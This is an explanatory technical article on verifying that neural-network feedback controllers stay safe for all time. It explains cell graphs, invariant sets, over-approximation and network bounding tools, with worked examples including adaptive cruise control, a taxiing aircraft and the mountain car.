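# Proving Neural Network Controllers Safe for All Time with Finite Cell Graphs

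## Keeping a network-controlled system safe for all time

A feedback controller reads the state of a physical system, called the plant, and computes the next command to it. In a car, for example, the controller might read the speed and the distance from the car ahead, then command the engine or the brakes. In a growing number of designs the controller is a neural network, a function whose numerical parameters are learned in training rather than derived by an engineer. Safety verification means proving mathematically that the plant never enters an unsafe state, such as a collision, from any permitted starting state. One family of methods divides the plant's possible states into finitely many regions, or cells, and checks a graph of the moves between them.

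Testing alone cannot prove that a network-controlled system is safe for all time. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained networks to replace a 1.22-gigabyte table of advice for pilots. The networks took up 103 kilobytes and agreed with the table 94.9 percent of the time. Some of the disagreements may be harmful, and simulation cannot rule this out because it covers only finitely many of the infinitely many ways two aircraft can meet.

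### The neural feedback loop

Time runs in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the system follows the rule

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), d(t)).

The state x(t) is a list of n real numbers that describes the plant at step t. The neural network π turns it into the control input u(t) = π(x(t)). The disturbance d(t) represents wind, sensor noise or modelling error, and the analyst assumes only that it lies in a known set D. The function f gives the plant's response. The initial set X₀ contains every state the system may start from. This arrangement is called a neural feedback loop, and it is safe if x(t) stays outside the unsafe set B at every step, for every start in X₀ and every sequence of disturbances from D.

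Most of the networks in this field are ReLU networks, which pass their input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and replaces negative entries with zero, except that the last layer skips the replacement. The last layer outputs either the control input itself or, if the controller chooses from a short list of actions, a score for each action, and the controller takes the action with the highest score.

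*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) uses adaptive cruise control as an example. Two cars drive in a straight line, the front one at a steady 28 metres per second. The state holds the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The network receives only the gap and the rear car's speed, both with some error, and at every step it either slows the rear car or speeds it up. When a network receives a measurement instead of the full state, π(x) includes the measuring, and d includes the sensor error. The unsafe set contains every state in which the gap is zero or less. A controller that always brakes is trivially safe, so the interesting networks are the ones that also keep up with the car in front.

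Real plants move continuously, so the function f describes the change over one sampling period, during which the controller holds its last output. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Johnson, 2018) uses this model. A proof about the stepwise loop covers only the sampling instants. To cover the time between them, the analyst also has to bound the motion over the whole period.

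### Reachable sets and the fiftieth step

For a set S of states, let the next-state set Post(S) contain every state that the loop can enter one step after being in S, for some disturbance in D. The reachable sets are R(0) = X₀ and R(t+1) = Post(R(t)). The loop is safe exactly when none of these sets intersects B.

Nobody can compute the sets exactly for most systems, and a neural network in the loop makes this harder, so verification tools compute over-approximations. An over-approximation of a set is certain to contain that set and may be larger. In practice it is often a box, with one lower and one upper bound per state variable. If the over-approximation misses B, so does the true set. Xiang and Johnson prove this as a one-line lemma, and the whole field relies on it. If the over-approximation touches B, the true set may still miss it, so the verdict is "inconclusive" rather than "unsafe".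 A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. Over-approximation provides soundness, but it also leads to inconclusive verdicts on some systems that are in fact safe.

Most tools apply this step by step up to a fixed horizon. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compared six of them on the twelve discrete-time problems of a 2025 verification competition. The horizons ran from 10 to 50 steps, and 50 steps last five seconds at ten decisions a second. Even over these short horizons, all six tools failed on two of the problems, a quadrotor with twelve state variables and a docking spacecraft with four.

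A proof that a controller is safe for 50 steps does not cover step 51. Suppose the rear car starts 20.2 metres behind the front one and a slightly miscalibrated network lets the gap shrink by 0.4 metres per step. After 50 steps the gap is 0.2 metres, so a 50-step check correctly passes, but the cars collide at the next step. A bounded check is enough for tasks that end, such as an encounter between two aircraft, which is over once they have passed each other. A cruise controller, a pacemaker or a thermostat has no such last step. Bacci and colleagues add that training runs in episodes of limited length, so only a proof without a time limit can establish that what the network learned still works beyond the longest episode it trained on.

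### Why longer horizons do not solve it

The obvious remedy is to keep going: compute the over-approximation for step 51, then 52, and never stop. This fails for two separate reasons.

One problem is that the surplus compounds, because each step starts from the previous over-approximation and adds more. For example, suppose a loop has two state variables, and each step rotates the state by 45 degrees about the origin and moves it 10% closer. If the initial set is an upright square centred on the origin, the true reachable set shrinks steadily, and after 50 steps its sides are about half a percent of their original length. But a tool that stores sets as upright boxes has to enclose a tilted square in an upright box at each step, which multiplies the width by √2. Together with the 10% contraction, this makes the box grow by a factor of 0.9 × √2, or about 1.27, per step. After 50 steps, the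 computed box is about 173,000 times as wide as the original square and contains any unsafe set nearby.

This is an extreme case of what Akinwande and colleagues call wrapping error. They name it as the likely reason their box-based tool did worse than CORA, a rival that uses shapes that can tilt, on benchmarks where a vehicle turns. Better shapes slow the error's growth but do not generally stop it. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, describes two well-known closed-loop verifiers as fundamentally limited to finite horizons for this reason, and *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) reports that the performance of automated tools falls off quickly as horizons lengthen. A controller that acts more often usually controls better, but it can be harder to verify because the same stretch of time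 contains more steps. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) points to earlier results in which raising the frequency shrank the region that the analysis could certify.

The other reason would remain even if every set were exact. A thousand safe sets do not imply that the next one is safe, so the analyst needs some justification for stopping.

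Bacci and colleagues give a test for when to stop computing the sets X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on. The computation stops at step k if X_k lies entirely inside the union of the earlier sets and none of the sets touches B. Any state in that union belongs to some X_i with i less than k, so its next state lies in X_{i+1}, which is either one of the earlier sets or X_k itself. Both are inside the union, so the system can never leave it.

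The test may never succeed. Bacci and colleagues tried three kinds of shape on the cruise-control problem. With rectangles, the over-approximation grew until it included a gap of zero, which made the result inconclusive. Octagons were tight enough to keep the gap positive, but they also tracked the absolute position of the cars. Because the cars keep driving down the road, each new octagon lay further along than the last, and the test never succeeded. The third shape ignored absolute position and kept only what mattered for the gap. It passed the test, but the researchers had to design it by hand for this problem, which required knowing what information to leave out.

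### Invariant sets

The stopping test checks for an invariant set, which is a set I of states that the system never leaves once inside. Such a set proves the system safe if three conditions hold.

1. Every initial state is in I.
2. Post(I) lies inside I.
3. I and B have no state in common.

Safety follows by induction. The system starts in I by the first condition. By the second, if it is in I at step t, it is also in I at step t+1, whatever the disturbance. It is therefore in I at every step, and by the third condition it is never in B. Only the second condition involves the dynamics, and it concerns a single step, so a computer can prove safety for all time with one finite calculation. That calculation can still use an over-approximation of Post(I), because if a set containing Post(I) lies inside I, so does Post(I).

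Checking that a proposed set is invariant is easier than finding one. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) treat the plant and controller as a single function and use an existing neural network verifier to prove that it maps every state in a box back into the same box. They consider it unlikely that a strongly nonlinear system has a box-shaped invariant set, so they train a second, invertible network to transform the state space into one where a box is invariant. This worked on all 45 of their test systems. Other researchers search for a formula whose level sets separate the system's trajectories from the unsafe region (a barrier certificate), or for an energy-like quantity that keeps falling along every trajectory (a Lyapunov function).

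The rotating loop shows why the shape matters. No upright box is invariant there, because the box around its image is always too wide in at least one direction. Any disc centred on the origin is invariant, and it can be approximated with boxes by laying a fine grid of small squares over it and keeping every square that touches it. The box around each small square's image is still larger than the image, but the excess is proportional to the size of the small square rather than the whole disc, and the loop's ten percent pull towards the centre compensates for it. Squares a fortieth as wide as the disc's radius are small enough, and covering the disc takes a little over 5,000 of them. If a procedure can pick out the right squares, nobody has to guess a suitable shape.

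### From continuous states to a finite graph

That procedure builds and searches a cell graph. It first divides the region of interest into finitely many cells, usually boxes. For each cell, it computes an over-approximation of the states the system can reach from there in one step, and draws an arrow to every cell that this set touches. Every step of the real system therefore follows an arrow, though some arrows may match no real step. The procedure then follows the arrows from the cells that contain initial states until it finds no new cells, which must happen eventually because there are finitely many. If none of the visited cells is unsafe, together they form an invariant set that contains no unsafe states, and the real system is safe for all time. If any visited cell is unsafe, the result is inconclusive, and smaller cells may help.

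The idea predates its use with neural networks and comes from the study of hybrid systems, in which a program that switches between modes interacts with a physical process that changes continuously. Computer scientists already knew how to check finite-state programs exhaustively, and in the 1990s they asked when a continuous system could be reduced to a finite one while preserving the properties they wanted to check. Rajeev Alur and David Dill had shown that this was possible for timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks. *Discrete Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* (Henzinger and Lafferriere, 2000) surveys the classes that allow an exact reduction, each of which tightly restricts either the continuous motion or the switching. *Hybrid Automata*, by Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, notes that even for very restricted hybrid systems, no algorithm can always decide whether the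 system can reach a given state. The handbook chapter *Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018) lists only three main classes for which safety is decidable.

In the 2000s, researchers in what became known as symbolic control stopped requiring their models to be exact. Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, replaced the continuous states with grid points, or "symbols", each of which stands for a cluster of states. They proved that such a model can match the original to any chosen precision if any two trajectories under the same input converge, which is a strong form of stability. If the state space is also bounded, the model is finite. They mainly wanted to design controllers, which required a match in both directions, so that failure to find a controller for the model would carry information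 about the real system. Verifying an existing controller only requires the graph to contain every real move, so the strong stability assumption can be dropped.

Research on safety verification began to cover neural controllers around 2018. Xiang and Johnson divided the set of possible network inputs into boxes and bounded the network's output on each one. On a small network with two inputs, going from 100 boxes to 2,500 visibly tightened the bounds and raised the computing time from 0.06 to 0.38 seconds. They used the boxes only to sharpen the estimate of the network's output, then propagated sets of states over a finite horizon in the usual way. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, divided the whole state space into cells and worked out which actions the network could choose in each cell and which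 cells could come next. They tested the method on a toy car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill and on aircraft collision avoidance. Their algorithm still ran for a preset number of steps, but it already computed everything a cell graph needs. In their 2024 study of a taxiing aircraft, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues represented the cells and moves as an explicit graph and followed its edges until the set of reachable cells stopped changing.

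## The cell graph and why a proof on it holds for the real system

In the notation of ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues, a cell graph is a pair ⟨C, E⟩, where C is the set of cells and E is the set of edges, or arrows, between them. Building one takes four steps.

1. Choose a bounded region G that contains every initial state, and cover it with finitely many cells. The usual choice is closed boxes, which include their own faces, so neighbouring cells share a face.
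2. Add one extra node, the outside cell, for all the states that are not in G.
3. For each cell c in G, compute an over-approximation P(c) of the next-state set Post(c). Post(c) is the true image of the cell, and P(c) is its computed image.
4. Draw an edge from c to c′ whenever P(c) and c′ have at least one state in common. The outside cell follows the same rule, so c has an edge to it unless P(c) lies entirely within G.

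A cell counts as initial if it contains any initial state, and as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The outside cell counts as unsafe. It needs no outgoing edges, because a path that reaches it is already unsafe.

*Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) labels cells in this cautious way for a vehicle that patrols a maze. A cell that touches an obstacle counts as an obstacle, but a cell counts as part of a target only if it lies wholly inside the target. The grid has 91,035 boxes and about 37 million transitions. It needs so many transitions because the aim is to design a controller, so the model has to cover 49 possible control inputs. When the controller already exists, the graph needs only the inputs that the network can produce in each cell.

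### Why the proof carries over

The central claim is that if no path in the graph leads from an initial cell to an unsafe one, the loop never enters the unsafe set B.

To prove it, take any real trajectory x(0), x(1), x(2), … and pick a cell c₀ that contains x(0). This is an initial cell. Now suppose that a path in the graph has followed the trajectory as far as a cell c_t in G that contains x(t). The next state x(t+1) is in Post(c_t), and therefore in P(c_t). It is also in some node c_{t+1}, because the cells and the outside cell together cover the whole state space. Since P(c_t) and c_{t+1} both contain x(t+1), the graph has an edge from c_t to c_{t+1}. By induction, the path follows the trajectory for as long as the trajectory stays in G. If the trajectory leaves G, the path reaches the outside cell at the same step.

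Suppose the trajectory entered B at step t. If it had stayed in G until then, c_t would contain an unsafe state, so a path from an initial cell would have reached an unsafe cell. If it had left G by then, the path would have reached the outside cell. Both cases contradict the assumption that no such path exists.

The argument holds for every t, so it has no time limit. It also covers every sequence of disturbances, because Post(c) includes the next states for all disturbances in D. It requires only that the computed images include every possible next state.

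A tool that samples each cell instead of bounding it cannot guarantee this. Julian and Kochenderfer tried 100 random samples per cell on their hill-climbing car, whose state space they had divided into 341,523 cells. An exhaustive check found 344,127 pairs of a cell and an action the network could choose there, and sampling missed one of them. A graph built from samples could therefore lack a real edge, so the absence of a path to an unsafe cell would not prove the system safe.

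The "real system" here is the loop described by f, π and D, so the proof holds for the physical system only if f, π and D include everything that system can do. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues verified a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Nobody can write down the set of all images that look like a runway, so they trained a second network to generate images from the aircraft's position and heading. Their guarantee covers only the images that this second network can produce.

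### A worked example

Consider a plant with one state variable, x⁺ = 1.2x + u, where x⁺ is the next state. Without control, the state grows by 20 percent at every step. The network computes

u = −0.8·ReLU(x) + 0.8·ReLU(−x),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, as before. Only one of the two terms is nonzero at a time, and in both cases u = −0.8x. The true loop is therefore x⁺ = 0.4x. States with |x| > 2 are unsafe, and the system may start anywhere in G = [−2, 2]. It is plainly safe, since each step brings x closer to zero.

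A simple tool bounds the control first and the plant second. On a cell [a, b], the network's output lies between −0.8b and −0.8a. The tool then allows any state in the cell to occur together with any control in that range, which gives the computed image

[1.2a − 0.8b, 1.2b − 0.8a].

With two cells, [−2, 0] and [0, 2], the check is inconclusive. The computed image of [0, 2] is [−1.6, 2.4], which extends beyond 2, so the graph has an edge from [0, 2] to the outside cell. By symmetry, [−2, 0] also has an edge to the outside cell.

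With four cells of width 1, the edge list is as follows.

| Cell | Control range | Computed image | Edges to | True image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, −1] | [0.8, 1.6] | [−1.6, 0.4] | [−2, −1], [−1, 0], [0, 1] | [−0.8, −0.4] |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 0.8] | [−1.2, 0.8] | [−2, −1], [−1, 0], [0, 1] | [−0.4, 0] |
| [0, 1] | [−0.8, 0] | [−0.8, 1.2] | [−1, 0], [0, 1], [1, 2] | [0, 0.4] |
| [1, 2] | [−1.6, −0.8] | [−0.4, 1.6] | [−1, 0], [0, 1], [1, 2] | [0.4, 0.8] |

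None of the twelve edges leads to the outside cell, and none of the four cells contains an unsafe state. The system therefore stays within [−2, 2] forever.

Smaller cells help here because the computed image is twice as wide as the cell, so the image of a narrower cell overshoots by less. If every cell has width w, the largest value in any computed image is 0.8 + 0.8w, which comes from the cell next to 2. This is less than 2 when w is below 1.5.

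The cell [1, 2] has an edge to itself because its computed image reaches up to 1.6. No real state stays in the cell, since the true loop sends all of it to [0.4, 0.8]. Reaching 1.6 would require x = 2 and u = −0.8, but the network outputs −0.8 only at x = 1. The computed image includes 1.6 because bounding the control and the plant separately ignores how u depends on x.

The self-loop does not affect the safety proof, because [1, 2] is a safe cell. It does prevent a proof that the system ever leaves [1, 2], even though the real system leaves after one step. Julian and Kochenderfer point out that a reachable cell that is its own successor remains in every later reachable set.

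### Why a failed check does not prove danger

The converse of the claim is false, because the graph of a safe system can still contain a path to an unsafe cell. The two-cell graph has an edge from [0, 2] to the outside cell, but no real state in [0, 2] moves there.

Computing every image exactly would not fully solve this. In the four-cell example, the true images give six edges instead of twelve, including one from [−2, −1] to [−1, 0] and another from [−1, 0] to [0, 1]. The second edge exists because the state 0 belongs to both cells and does not move. But a trajectory that starts in [−2, −1] stays negative forever, so it never reaches [0, 1], even though the two edges form a path there. The graph records only the current cell, so each step must allow for every state in that cell.

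It can be hard to tell a false alarm from a real danger. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, studied a controller that drives a car past two obstacles. It had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but when they propagated boxes of states, they found a possible collision at the third step. Changing the controller's action in 39 small regions was enough to obtain a proof. The simulated runs almost never visited several of those regions. The original controller may have had rare failures there that the simulations missed, or the over-approximation may have been too coarse.

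The cell graph method is sound but not complete, so it can fail to prove that a safe system is safe. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes earlier forward analyses of aircraft collision avoidance as sound but not complete too.

### Simulation and existential abstraction

The cell graph simulates the system, meaning that whenever a state x belongs to a cell c and the system moves from x to x′, the graph has an edge from c to a cell that contains x′. This sense of "simulation" is unrelated to running a model on a computer. *Invariant Checking for SMT-based Systems with Quantifiers* (2024) gives the general consequence: for every path of the original system, the simulating system has a path of the same length whose states match it step by step. The soundness proof above is this fact applied to cells.

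The construction is also called existential abstraction. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes it as grouping the concrete states of a system into abstract ones and carrying over every transition. It is called existential because one abstract state has a transition to another if there exists a transition from some member of the first to some member of the second. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023) define their finite models this way in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, and Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) use the term for cells with a neural controller in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. Strictly speaking, the existential abstraction in the worked example has only the six edges that come from real moves. The computed graph has six more, but it still simulates the real system because adding edges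 preserves the simulation.

A simulation works in one direction only. If every path in the graph has some property, such as avoiding the unsafe cells, every real trajectory has it too. But if only some paths have a property, such as reaching an unsafe cell, the real system may or may not have a trajectory with that property. A match in both directions, such as the one Pola and colleagues sought, would let more conclusions carry over to the real system.

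Using cells instead of other abstract states loses little generality. Reissig and colleagues use a relation stricter than simulation because their controllers receive only the name of a cell. They prove that, under a mild technical condition, if some abstraction related to the plant in this way can solve a control problem, an abstraction whose states are sets covering the state space can solve it too. Those sets need not be boxes, however, and there may be infinitely many of them.

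### Shared faces and rounding

Neighbouring cells meet at their faces, and a rule that mishandles these boundaries can miss a real transition. For example, the four cells from the worked example could be used with the loop x⁺ = 1 + 2·ReLU(x) and initial states in [−1, 0]. Every initial state then goes to exactly 1 and then to 3, which is unsafe. A tool that counts only overlaps of positive width finds no successor for [−1, 0], because the single point 1 has no width, so it wrongly reports that the system is safe. The rule for closed boxes, which Majumdar and colleagues also use, counts a box and a cell as overlapping if they share even a single point. Since 1 belongs to both [0, 1] and [1, 2], the graph has edges from [−1, 0] to both cells, and both have edges to the outside cell.

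The alternative is to assign each face to one neighbouring cell, so that every state has exactly one cell. This is sound if the edge test respects the assignment, but fragile when the controller acts on the name of the cell instead of the exact state. Reissig and colleagues note that any measurement error, however small, can then put a state near a face into the wrong cell.

The model must also apply measurement error to the state that the controller reads. Reissig and colleagues give an example with four states, two of which the sensor can confuse. If the analyst instead models the error as uncertainty about the plant's next state, and assumes that the controller reads that state correctly, the controller always reaches its goal in the model. In the real loop, the sensor can misread the same state at every step, and the system then stays there forever. For a neural controller, P(c) must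 allow for every reading that the sensor could give when the true state is in c, including readings that lie outside c.

Rounding in computer arithmetic can cause the same kind of failure. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* mentions that tools for verifying networks sometimes lose soundness because of floating-point errors. In the scalar example, the largest value computed from the cells [−2, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5] and [0.5, 2] is exactly 2, so an error in the last digit could change the verdict. The remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

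### Trajectories that leave the grid

The outside cell is easy to forget because a program that looks up overlapping cells finds only the cells in its list. Suppose the controller in the worked example fails, so that x⁺ = 1.2x and the cell [0, 2] has the image [0, 2.4]. A program that ignores the part beyond 2 finds no edge out of the grid and reports a proof, although the state 1.9 moves to 2.28. Julian and Kochenderfer omit the outside cell and define the next states as a subset of the gridded region, which is correct only if the plant cannot leave that region. Reissig and colleagues instead surround the grid with unbounded boxes, which they call overflow symbols, and give them no outgoing transitions.

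Leaving the region is sometimes a success. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) analyses ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An encounter begins when another aircraft comes within sensor range, which the paper sets at 8,000 feet, and the task ends when that aircraft leaves the range. In a cell graph, the analyst could send these departures to a safe final node, while any other exit from the grid would still lead to the outside cell.

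Other variables grow without limit even when the system is behaving safely. If a vehicle keeps turning left, its heading angle keeps increasing, but its behaviour repeats after each full turn. Reissig and colleagues prove that cells a full period apart can then share one node. They cover their patrolling vehicle's heading with 35 intervals, however many times the vehicle turns. For cruise control, Kresse and colleagues use only the gap and the relative speed, and leave out the absolute position, which the octagons of Bacci and colleagues could not handle.

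### Motion between control updates

Like any proof about the stepwise loop, the soundness proof covers only the sampling instants. Clavière and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu as "not totally sound" for this reason. With their numbers, the two aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second, the controller acts once a second, and a collision means coming within 500 feet. If the aircraft meet head-on, they can be 650 feet apart at one update and 650 feet apart again at the next, even though they collided in between.

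Kresse and colleagues compute two over-approximations to deal with this. If the plant is in state s and the controller holds the action a, let Φ_r(s, a) be the state after a further time r. For a set S and an update period Δ, they define

Post(S, a) = {Φ_Δ(s, a) : s in S},

Tube(S, a) = {Φ_r(s, a) : s in S, 0 ≤ r ≤ Δ}.

Post contains the states at the next update, while Tube contains every state on the way there. Post still determines the edges of the cell graph, because the controller acts only at updates. Tube changes which cells are labeled unsafe. A cell is now unsafe if the tube from it touches B for at least one action the network can choose there. The proof then covers continuous time, because a trajectory that is in c_t at one update stays inside the tube from c_t until the next.

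The extra check made a difference in one of the experiments, on spacecraft docking. The method repairs a controller by looking for another action at the point where the proof fails. In 21 cases, no action it tried there kept the whole path to the next update safe, so it had to go back a further step.

A simpler but coarser option is to enlarge the unsafe set and check only the updates. Reissig and colleagues allow for this by making the requirement stricter at the sampling instants. In the aircraft example, every moment is within half a second of an update, and the distance between the aircraft changes by at most 650 feet in that time. Proving that they are at least 1,150 feet apart at every update, including the one that ends the encounter, therefore proves that they never come within 500 feet of each other. The larger margin may make the check inconclusive for a safe controller.

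Clavière and colleagues add the current command to the state because the positions, headings and speeds of the aircraft are not enough to determine what happens next. In their model, the controller needs time to compute, so the command it works out in one period takes effect in the next. A graph that applied each new command immediately could miss real moves. ACAS Xu also uses its previous advice to choose which of its networks to run. With the command included in the state, each box in a cell graph becomes five nodes, one for each possible command.

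## Computing which cells can follow which

Most of the work in building a cell graph is computing the images P(c). The usual procedure bounds the network's output on the cell c, propagates the cell and those bounds through the plant, and lists the cells that the result touches.

The taxiing aircraft of Katz and colleagues makes a good example. Its state consists of the distance p from the centre line, in metres, and the heading error θ. The aircraft rolls at v = 5 metres per second, its front and rear wheels are L = 5 metres apart, and the network sets the steering angle φ. Over a time step Δt, the model is

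p⁺ = p + v Δt sin θ,

θ⁺ = θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ.

Suppose Δt is one second and every cell is 0.2 metres by 0.5 degrees. For the cell with p from 2.0 to 2.2 metres and θ from 4.0 to 4.5 degrees, the calculation might go as follows.

1. A verification tool proves that φ lies between −4.8 and −2.2 degrees everywhere in the cell.
2. Sine and tangent both increase over these angles, so the lowest inputs give the lowest outputs and the highest inputs give the highest. This puts p⁺ between 2.35 and 2.59 metres and θ⁺ between −0.81 and 2.30 degrees.
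3. That box touches two columns of cells and seven rows, so the cell gets 14 edges.

The image is 3.1 degrees tall, although the cell is half a degree tall. Most of the difference comes from the steering range, so a tighter bound on the network would remove many edges.

The third stage takes little computation on a regular grid, because dividing an image's bounds by the cell width gives the first and last cell it touches. If a bound falls exactly on a face, the cells on both sides count. Julian and Kochenderfer's pseudocode instead compares each image with every cell, which would take more than 100 billion comparisons for their 341,523-cell grid.

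### Discrete and continuous commands

When the controller chooses from a short list of actions, the first stage runs one query per action to check whether the cell contains a point where that action scores at least as high as all the others. Ties count because the controller might break them either way. The tool drops an action only if it proves that no such point exists, and keeps it if it finds one or runs out of time. Keeping an impossible action can add spurious transitions but cannot lose a real one. The plant stage then runs once for each remaining action, and the cell gets an edge to every cell that any of the resulting images touches.

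When the command is a continuous number, the tool looks for its minimum and maximum over the cell. Katz and colleagues did this for 16,384 cells, dividing each of the two state variables into 128 intervals. Because their network works from generated images, each search also covered two extra inputs that vary the appearance of the runway. The search repeatedly split this four-dimensional box until it had bounded the optimum to within 0.0001. An edge calculation should use the proved outer bound, because the most extreme value the search found can fall short of the true extreme by as much as this tolerance.

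### How tools bound a network

The main families of tools differ in how much they remember about the way a network's neurons depend on one another. A tiny network shows the difference:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x).

Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from −1 to 0, then stays at 1. The true output range on the cell [−1, 1] is therefore [0, 1].

**Interval bound propagation** computes a lower and an upper bound for the result of each operation in turn. The first term lies in [0, 2] and the second in [0, 1], so their difference lies in [−1, 2]. This range is three times as wide as the true range because the calculation treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same x.

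**Linear bound propagation** keeps the bounds as linear functions of the input. If a neuron's input z ranges over [ℓ, u] and does not change sign, the ReLU is already linear there. If ℓ < 0 < u, two lines enclose it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), for any α between 0 and 1.

In the example, x + 1 is never negative on the cell, so the first term is exactly x + 1. The second term lies between αx and (x + 1)/2. Subtracting the upper line gives y ≥ (x + 1)/2, which is at least 0. Subtracting the lower line gives y ≤ 1 + (1 − α)x, which reaches 2 if α = 0 but is at most 1 if α = 1, so choosing α = 1 gives the exact range of y, from 0 to 1.

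Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how α,β-CROWN, a leading tool of this kind, applies the idea to deep networks. The tool works backwards from the output. At each ReLU layer it replaces every neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient, and then substitutes the weights of the previous layer. The result is a linear function of the input, whose minimum over a box lies at a corner. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, but the tool first needs bounds on each neuron's input, which it can get by running the same procedure on the earlier layers.

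If the result is too loose, the tool splits the box and tries again on each part. Fewer neurons change sign on smaller boxes, so more of the lines are exact. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these boxes at once. This splitting happens inside a single query and doesn't change the cells of the graph. Some other tools propagate zonotopes, symmetric shapes with flat faces that also record how the neurons depend on shared inputs. Katz and colleagues used one of these tools, DeepZ.

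**Exact set propagation** passes the set through the network layer by layer without approximating it. A linear layer turns a flat-sided set into another flat-sided set. A neuron that changes sign on the set cuts it in two, and the network is linear on each piece. In the example, the pieces are y = x + 1 on [−1, 0] and y = 1 on [0, 1], which together give the true range. In a larger network, every neuron that changes sign can double the number of pieces, so tools such as NNV and nnenum, which store the pieces as star sets, also offer over-approximations.

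**Mixed-integer and SMT solving** treat each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases. A mixed-integer solver represents the choice with a 0-or-1 variable. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches the cases and uses logic to discard impossible combinations. Both are exact in principle, but the problem is NP-complete, so the running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Li and colleagues add that these solvers make little use of graphics processors. Small cells also help with these methods, since few neurons change sign within each cell. Julian and Kochenderfer point out that checking many small regions may therefore take no longer than checking a few large ones.

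### The tools in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best verifiers now combine linear bounds with splitting on graphics processors. One long-standing test in the competition consists of 186 questions about the 45 networks of an ACAS Xu prototype, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. When researchers first posed these questions, answers took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three of the thirteen tools answered all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 properties and refuting 47. A deliberately simple entry that used linear bounds without splitting proved only 54.

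α,β-CROWN came first overall. Second was Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. Verification is also reaching ordinary engineering software: MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* documents an add-on that has made the winning tool available in MATLAB since release R2026a.

These results cannot be used directly to estimate how long a cell graph takes to build, because the competition includes a few thousand queries, many of them hard, while a cell graph can require millions of easy ones. The 32.8 million queries in Julian and Kochenderfer's aircraft study took an average of 0.02 seconds each. At 116 seconds each, they would have taken about 120 years on one processor.

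Tools that analyse the whole control loop work with smaller networks than the best tools for isolated networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four tools attempted twelve control problems, with controllers of at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The problems and, with few exceptions, the verdicts were the same as in 2025. The organisers say the remaining difficulty probably comes partly from the repeated interaction between network and plant. Building a cell graph requires analysing only a single step of this interaction at a time, but the analysis must be repeated for every cell.

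### Bounding the plant

In the taxiing example, both formulas increase with every input, so evaluating them at two corners of the input box gives the whole image. If a formula increases in some inputs and decreases in others, the lower bound uses the lowest values of the first group and the highest values of the second, and the upper bound does the reverse. Immrax, one of the four tools in Sasaki and colleagues' competition, uses a generalisation of this idea called mixed monotonicity. Two others, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, use Taylor models, which approximate the plant's motion with a polynomial and add an interval that covers the error.

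The hill-climbing car of Julian and Kochenderfer, usually called the mountain car, needs a little more care. Its position p and velocity v change according to

p⁺ = p + v,

v⁺ = v + 0.0015(u + δ) − 0.0025 cos(3p),

where u is −1, 0 or 1 and the disturbance δ can take any value between −w and w. The cosine is not monotone over the whole track. It peaks at p = 0, so a cell that contains this point needs the value 1 as an upper bound, even though the cosine is lower at both ends of the cell.

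A box also fits the image poorly. One of its corners combines the largest next position with the smallest next velocity, which would require v to be both high and low. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore bound the difference v⁺ − p⁺ as well. The current velocity cancels out of this difference, and the two extra bounds cut the impossible corners off the box. As a check, they applied the equations to 500 random points from one cell, and all the resulting points landed inside the polygon.

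Disturbances enlarge the image because its bounds must allow for their most extreme effects. For the car, the bounds use δ = −w for the lowest next velocity and δ = w for the highest, which makes the image taller by 0.003w. Smaller cells do not reduce this extra height, because the disturbance can actually produce the states it covers. A cell on a very fine grid can therefore have several successors even if all the bounds are exact.

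Bounding the controller and the plant separately is practical because any network verifier can bound the controller. But it ignores how the command depends on the state, as in the scalar example. Li and colleagues show how to bound the two together in one calculation, which can reduce the resulting error.

### The mountain car

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) carried out the whole procedure at a scale that shows how much computation it requires. They solved the hill-climbing problem on a coarse grid of positions and velocities, then trained a network with five hidden layers of 30 neurons each to imitate the solution. The network chose the same action as the solution 97.8 percent of the time.

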